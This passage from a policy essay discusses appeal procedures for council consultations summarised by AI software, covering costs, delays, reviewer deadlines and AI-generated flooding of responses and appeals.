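Four of the disputes ended within a year, including those over the exam grades and over Stanford's allocation of Covid vaccines. In each, the harm was immediate, people could tell who had caused it, and the organisation had an easy alternative. The resident has two of these advantages, because the error is easy to trace and rereading the responses takes little effort. But losing a condition from a summary is a much less obvious harm than losing a university place, so she may struggle to interest anyone else.

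Joining a group helps attract attention, but Pi and colleagues found that even well-organised campaigns stalled when nobody could enforce a result. They also found that organisations often delayed or narrowed the changes that campaigns had won. A reviewer should therefore set a date for each correction and check that the council has made it.

The study can't show how often organisations resist, because Pi and colleagues chose cases that had become public. A council that quietly fixed an error after one email would not have been included. The list is best used to prepare for possible tactics, not to predict how an ordinary council will behave.

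### Cost, delay and flooding

Appeals take staff time, which is what councils hoped to save by using AI. If 5,000 people respond, 2% of them appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, the reviewers need 50 hours. That is more than twice the 22 hours that experts spent checking results in the Consult trial, but small compared with reading everything by hand. If 20% appeal, the reviewers need 500 hours. That many appeals would suggest a fault in the categories, though, which the council could fix once instead of 1,000 times.

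Small councils may not have anyone qualified to review a model. Weinberg says that public institutions often lack technical staff and waive their rights to audit suppliers. Mushkani would adjust the requirements to the stakes. A minimal version would need public notice of the system and its limits, documentation, a way to complain and regular reviews, but not a standing panel of residents. Several councils could also share a reviewer, who would be more independent because they wouldn't work for any one council.

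Delay is a more serious objection, because opponents of a project may benefit from it even if they lose every appeal. The council could publish a draft summary and accept appeals for three weeks before councillors meet. Later appeals could still correct the record, but they would delay the decision only if the alleged error was big enough to change the summary's overall account of people's views. For example, the council would delay its decision for evidence that the software had misread 100 conditional responses, but never for an appeal about one label.

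The council also has to decide what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline. Abiri says silence should not count as a refusal, since an organisation could then defeat appeals by ignoring them. But if an appeal succeeded whenever the reviewer was silent, a campaign could file thousands and win those the reviewer had no time to read. It would be safer to mark the entry as disputed, tell councillors how many such entries there are, and pass the case to the independent office.

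Organised flooding can begin in the consultation. The Consultation Institute warns of campaigns that use AI to submit hundreds of near-identical responses, and advises public bodies to identify them, handle them separately and record that they exist. The same software could write appeals as easily. Allowing people to appeal only about their own entries would help, but fake respondents who got through the consultation would also gain a right to appeal. The council therefore needs to check that respondents are real before it opens appeals.

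Reviewers can group appeals that make the same argument and answer them together, as American agencies can with identical comments, but they should not dismiss appeals because a campaign organised them. If 300 people send the same complaint about the missing "unless", the reviewer can compare 30 of their responses with the labels. If the labels are right, one reply will do for all 300. If most are wrong, the campaign has found the systematic error that the resident couldn't prove by herself.
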